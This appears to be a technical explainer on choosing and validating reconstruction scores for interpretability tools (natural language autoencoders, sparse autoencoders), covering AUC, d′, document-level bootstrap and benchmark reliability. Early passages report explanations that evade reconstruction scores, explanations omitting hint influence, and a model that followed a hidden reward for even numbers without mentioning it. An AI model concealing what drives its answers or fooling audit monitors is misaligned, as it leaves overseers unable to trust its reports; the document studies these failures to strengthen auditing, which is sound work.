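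Judging by the results for all the stories, the swap should remove most of the drops for "market", "mirror" and "paint". A probe would help less. Of 1,200 claims about the person, place or object, 733 were false. Dingeto's probes confidently contradicted only 27 claims, all of them false, and for 63% of the claims their output was too uncertain to give a verdict.

Dingeto's remedy is to retrain the model under study alongside extra linear classifiers that learn to read chosen facts from the activation, which pushes the model to keep those facts readable. A new NLA for the retrained story model correctly places Mia in the forest with a compass, and flipping any of these three facts lowers the score by 0.32 or 0.33. It also correctly describes her as juggling, but flipping that fact changes the score by 0.00, so the NLA got it right by chance, out of eight possible activities.

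The same method made probes much more reliable in Pythia-160M. Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with whichever false word kept the reconstruction score highest. These substitutions avoided about 87% of the score penalty for a random false word, so the reconstruction score was nearly useless against deliberate deception. A probe still ranked true words above these false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for the model without the extra training. The protection covers only the chosen facts, and anyone auditing an existing model would have to train it further.

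Flipping the claims in an explanation also can't reveal what the explanation leaves out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to an answer, to see whether the hints had caused the choice. A linear probe could detect this influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

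When a claim concerns the model's reasoning and no probe is available, an auditor can test whether editing the claim changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. The model usually answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and added the resulting difference in the reconstruction to the activation at one token, as in the rhyming experiment. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The result is better evidence than a high reconstruction score that the explanation captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

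## Testing which score separates best

Once the graded set exists, you can choose a score by applying each candidate to every good and poisoned reconstruction and counting how often the good one scores higher.

### Two measures of separation

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good reconstruction scores above a randomly chosen bad one. Ties count as half:

AUC = P(good > bad) + ½ P(good = bad)

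An AUC of 1 means the two groups' scores do not overlap, 0.5 means the score separates the groups no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank bad reconstructions above good ones.

The standardized gap d′ ("d-prime") divides the difference between the group averages by the typical spread within the groups:

d′ = (mean of good − mean of bad) / √((variance of good + variance of bad) / 2)

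If both groups follow normal distributions, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the cosine similarity at some layer averages 0.9975 for good reconstructions and 0.9950 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 in each group. The gap is only 0.0025, but that is five standard deviations (d′ = 5). The AUC is 0.9998, so if we pair a good reconstruction with a bad one, the score misranks about two pairs in 10,000. Another score averages 0.6 for good reconstructions and 0.1 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Its gap is 200 times as large but only one standard deviation (d′ = 1), so its AUC is 0.76 and it misranks almost one pair in four.

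AUC is the safer default because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, and an extreme value counts no more than any other. With d′, a single extreme value can inflate the variance so much that even a score that ranks every item correctly gets a d′ near zero. But d′ is useful when several scores have an AUC close to 1, since it shows which one separates the distributions by the widest margin.

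*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used d′ and AUC to compare four measures of similarity between neural networks. The test, on 35 vision models from six families, was whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to models from the same family than to models from different families. The best measure, which correlates two models' tables of distances between images, had a d′ of 3.95 and an AUC of 0.93. The worst, which first fits an unrestricted linear map from one model to the other, had a d′ of 2.02 and an AUC of 0.81.

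With normal distributions, a d′ of 3.95 would imply an AUC of 0.997. The reported AUC is lower, and one likely reason is that Wu and colleagues averaged d′ over separate pairs of families but computed a single AUC for all the comparisons together. The single AUC applies the same threshold to families with different baseline similarities. Pooling reconstructions from layers with different floors causes the same problem, so each layer needs its own AUC.

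### What rescaling can change

Applying the same strictly increasing transformation to every score preserves their order and therefore their AUC. Normalizing cosines by one fixed floor is such a transformation, so it makes them easier to read but no better at separating good reconstructions from bad ones. Rounding can change the AUC because it can turn a correct ranking into a tie, as happened when bfloat16 rounded the cosines of 0.995 and 0.9975 to the same value.

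A correction that acts differently on each item can change the ranking. Suppose a good reconstruction has a squared error of 60 on an activation whose content has a squared length of 200. A bad reconstruction of another activation has a squared error of 25, but the content's squared length is also 25, so the reconstruction has lost all of it. Squared error ranks the bad reconstruction first. Dividing each error by the squared length of the content gives 0.3 for the good one and 1 for the bad one, which reverses the order. Centring can also change the ranking, because the same offset affects the cosine more when an activation has little content.

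### Same activation or any activation

Ordinary AUC compares good and bad reconstructions of different activations. The paired version is the share of activations whose good reconstruction outscores the bad one. If bad scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9 and each good score is 0.01 above its partner, the paired version is 100%, but ordinary AUC is only 0.51.

Both numbers are correct, but someone comparing two tools on the same texts needs the paired win rate, while an auditor with one reconstruction and a fixed threshold needs the ordinary AUC.

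Comparing two reconstructions of the same activation also makes some scores redundant. Squared error, per-token FVE and uncentred normalized MSE then differ only by constants, so they always rank the two reconstructions the same way. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking if both reconstructions have the activation's length. Centred cosine, content error and downstream loss can still rank them differently.

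Two scores should also be compared on the same reconstructions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a difference between two averages on the same items:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of results. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller wrote the formula to compare language models that answer the same questions, but it applies equally to the paired win rates of two reconstruction scores.

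### Resample documents, not tokens

Neighbouring tokens have correlated activations, so 10,000 tokens from 50 documents provide much less evidence than 10,000 tokens from separate documents. Miller measured the effect of this kind of clustering on ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treated questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 for a multilingual maths test and only 1.10 for another reading test.

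A bootstrap over documents takes care of this:

1. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the tokens of each.
2. Compute the AUC of every score on this sample, and the differences between scores.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, resamples whole clusters in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases, and includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. You can run a similar test on reconstructions by splitting the good ones at random by document and computing the AUC between the halves. If the interval excludes 0.5, something is wrong with the procedure.

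Resampling texts captures variation between texts but not between training runs. The intervals in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* come from 5,000 resamples of 200 sequences, with only one training run per condition. Even without variation between runs, the standardized gap in loss score between the paper's smallest and largest models was only about 0.14 with eight active features, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.54 for normal distributions.

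Pooled ratios such as FVE can have very wide bootstrap intervals. In the earlier test set of 1,000 tokens, reconstructing only the huge token gave an FVE of 0.990. If every token comes from a different text, about 37% of bootstrap samples will miss the huge token and have an FVE of 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.997. Such a wide interval is appropriate because the result depends on a single token. If every text starts with a huge token, each bootstrap sample includes one for every text drawn, and the interval is much narrower.

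### Discriminative power

Researchers who evaluate search engines have also long had dozens of scores for a ranked list of documents and no obvious way to choose among them. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, proposed comparing scores by their discriminative power, the share of system pairs whose scores differ by a statistically significant amount. For each score, the method runs a paired bootstrap test on every pair of systems, keeping the systems, test queries and significance level the same. It also estimates how large a difference has to be to count as significant.

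*On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007) applied this method to 15 systems (105 pairs) with 1,000 bootstrap samples. One of the scores gives documents progressively less credit beyond a chosen rank, and it quickly became less sensitive as that rank increased.

Separate tests of 105 pairs at the 5% level would be expected to find about five differences even if no pair differed. A tools page of NTCIR, a Japanese project for evaluating search systems, therefore recommends testing all pairs at the same time. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons, including any the user might prefer not to report.

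*Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) adds a way to choose a test's sample size. For each candidate size, it draws 300 random subsets of queries and records how often a pair of systems differs significantly. The smallest size at which this happens 80% of the time is the amount of data the score needs. Two reconstruction scores with similar AUCs may need very different amounts.

The method carries over, with tools in place of search systems and documents in place of queries. However, a score can reliably separate tools for irrelevant reasons. The length of an NLA's explanations might distinguish most tools, but it doesn't measure reconstruction. The graded set solves this problem because its correct order is known. Its five blends with the mean form ten pairs, and you can count how many pairs a score separates and how many it puts in the wrong order.

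### How reliable are SAE benchmarks?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied tests of this kind to six evaluations from SAEBench. One test measured noise by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If two SAEs are each evaluated once, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those runs for the difference to be reliable.

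Another test checked whether the evaluations track real quality. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions and trained 35 SAEs on them, covering five designs and seven sparsity levels. The last column below gives the rank correlation between each evaluation's scores and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the known ones.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with known features |
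|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | 0.025 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few SAE features. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal delete features and measure the effect on existing classifiers, to see whether the SAE keeps different concepts separate. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score. Spurious correlation removal with 10 features ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, scores on both evaluations also got worse as training went on.

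These results weaken some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found them best on five measures, but Chanin advises against using two of the five.

Sparse probing with 16 features saturated but did not fail completely. Its accuracy on single known features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the SAEs' match to the known directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The rank correlation between accuracy and match was still +0.49.

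Reconstruction scores did well in a third test, which compared the differences between four SAEs with the random movement of each SAE's score during training. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 10.4 for KL, 8.4 for cross-entropy loss and 1.8 for automatic feature descriptions. With four nearly identical Matryoshka variants, each trained three times, only seven of 34 scores had a reliable signal, including explained variance but not KL or cross-entropy. On nine scores, a different variant came out best in each of the three sets of training runs.

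So variance scores are unusually consistent, at least in this layer of Gemma-2-2B. But Chanin notes that an arbitrary function would also pass this kind of test if it were repeatable, so passing doesn't show that the scores are correct. The layer was also favourable, because Chanin left special tokens out of training, and without those tokens PC1 holds only about 15% of the variance in the middle of this model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same test might reward consistency in reconstructing a few tokens with huge activations.

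Chanin also ran a test analogous to poisoned reconstructions, shuffling an SAE's decoder directions to ruin its output. The broken SAE scored 0.857 on sparse probing and the intact one 0.858, because sparse probing uses only the encoder. On an evaluation that edits activations through the decoder, the score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Even an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so that metric has a high floor.

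A score that works well in one setting may not work well in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a benchmark with four tests in which no similarity measure did well across all tests and domains. The comparison is therefore worth running on the layer you intend to use.

### A worked example with two layers

The following layers and reconstructions are invented. Each text has 100 tokens. In the offset layer, every activation has a component of 30 along a fixed direction v. In the huge-token layer, the first activation of each text has a component of 1,000 along v and no other content, and the remaining activations have no component along v. All other content is orthogonal to v, with length 5 per token in half of the texts ("thin texts") and 15 in the other half ("rich texts").

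The good reconstruction gets the component along v right and recovers 70% of the content's squared length. There are three poisons:

- **Wrong text:** the activation at the same position in another text.
- **Faded content:** like the good reconstruction, but with only 10% of the content's squared length.
- **Halved component:** like the good reconstruction, but with half the right component along v.

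We compute each score once per text. We average cosines over the text's tokens, while FVE and content error divide the text's total error by its total squared distance from the mean of ordinary tokens. If we scored single tokens instead, huge tokens would make up only 1% of the items and hardly affect the AUC, although they dominate published FVE.

| Layer and poison | Raw cosine | Centred cosine | FVE | Content error |
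|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, wrong text | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Offset, faded content | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Offset, halved component | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huge tokens, wrong text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Huge tokens, faded content | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Huge tokens, halved component | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The entries are AUCs, with content error reversed so that higher is better. In the offset layer, good reconstructions have a raw cosine of 0.996 on thin texts and 0.970 on rich ones, while reconstructions with faded content have 0.988 and 0.906. The good reconstruction scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, but a good reconstruction of a rich text scores below a faded one of a thin text. FVE has the same problem in the huge-token layer, where good reconstructions score 0.9993 and 0.9935 and faded ones 0.9978 and 0.9804.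 In both cases the component along v dominates the score's denominator, so losing a little content from a rich text lowers the score more than losing almost all of it from a thin one.

The bottom row shows the opposite failure. Halving the huge component doesn't change the direction of any activation, and content error excludes v, so only FVE drops, from about 0.99 to 0.75.

An auditor with a fixed threshold can use any of three scores in the offset layer, but no single score is enough in the huge-token layer, where content error and FVE together cover all three poisons. Averaging each column would hide this, because FVE has the best average in that layer, 0.88 against 0.83 for the others, although it is the only score that does poorly on the content. It is better to look at each poison separately and check the worst result.

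The choice of metric changes when comparing two tools on the same texts. The paired win rate is 100% wherever the table has 0.75 or 0.88, and 50% in the three tied cells. FVE alone would then be enough in both layers, but only because the good and faded reconstructions get the huge token exactly right. If the better tool's huge component were off by 4%, the extra squared error of 1,600 would exceed its advantage of 1,485 on a thin text, and the faded reconstruction would have the higher FVE.

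The results also depend on the exact formula. If FVE in the offset layer divided every error by the variance of the whole layer instead of the text's own, its AUC for faded content would fall from 1.00 to 0.75. Anyone publishing the chosen score should therefore include:

- the formula, with the source of the mean, the denominator and the unit of analysis;
- the token filter and the share of tokens it removed;
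- the floor, meaning the scores of the layer mean and of the wrong text;
- the AUC or paired win rate for each poison, with a document-level interval and the number of documents.

When a score separates the reconstructions perfectly, the bootstrap interval has no width, because every bootstrap sample is perfect too. The "rule of three" instead puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at roughly 3 divided by the number of independent texts. If the good reconstruction wins on all of 200 texts, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%.

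### Choose on one set, validate on another

The best result among many candidates is usually partly luck. Suppose you try 20 worthless scores, each with a true paired win rate of 50%, on 50 texts. If their errors are independent, the best of them will win on about 63% of the texts on average. On fresh documents, that score would win only about half the time. Researchers should set the number of candidates and the pass mark before looking at the results, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its bounds in advance.

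At least one kind of poison should be kept out of the selection and used only for validation, because new documents alone don't show how well a score detects an untested poison. In the huge-token layer above, a test with only the wrong text and faded content would give raw cosine a perfect AUC, however many new texts were added. Its AUC on the halved component would be 0.50.
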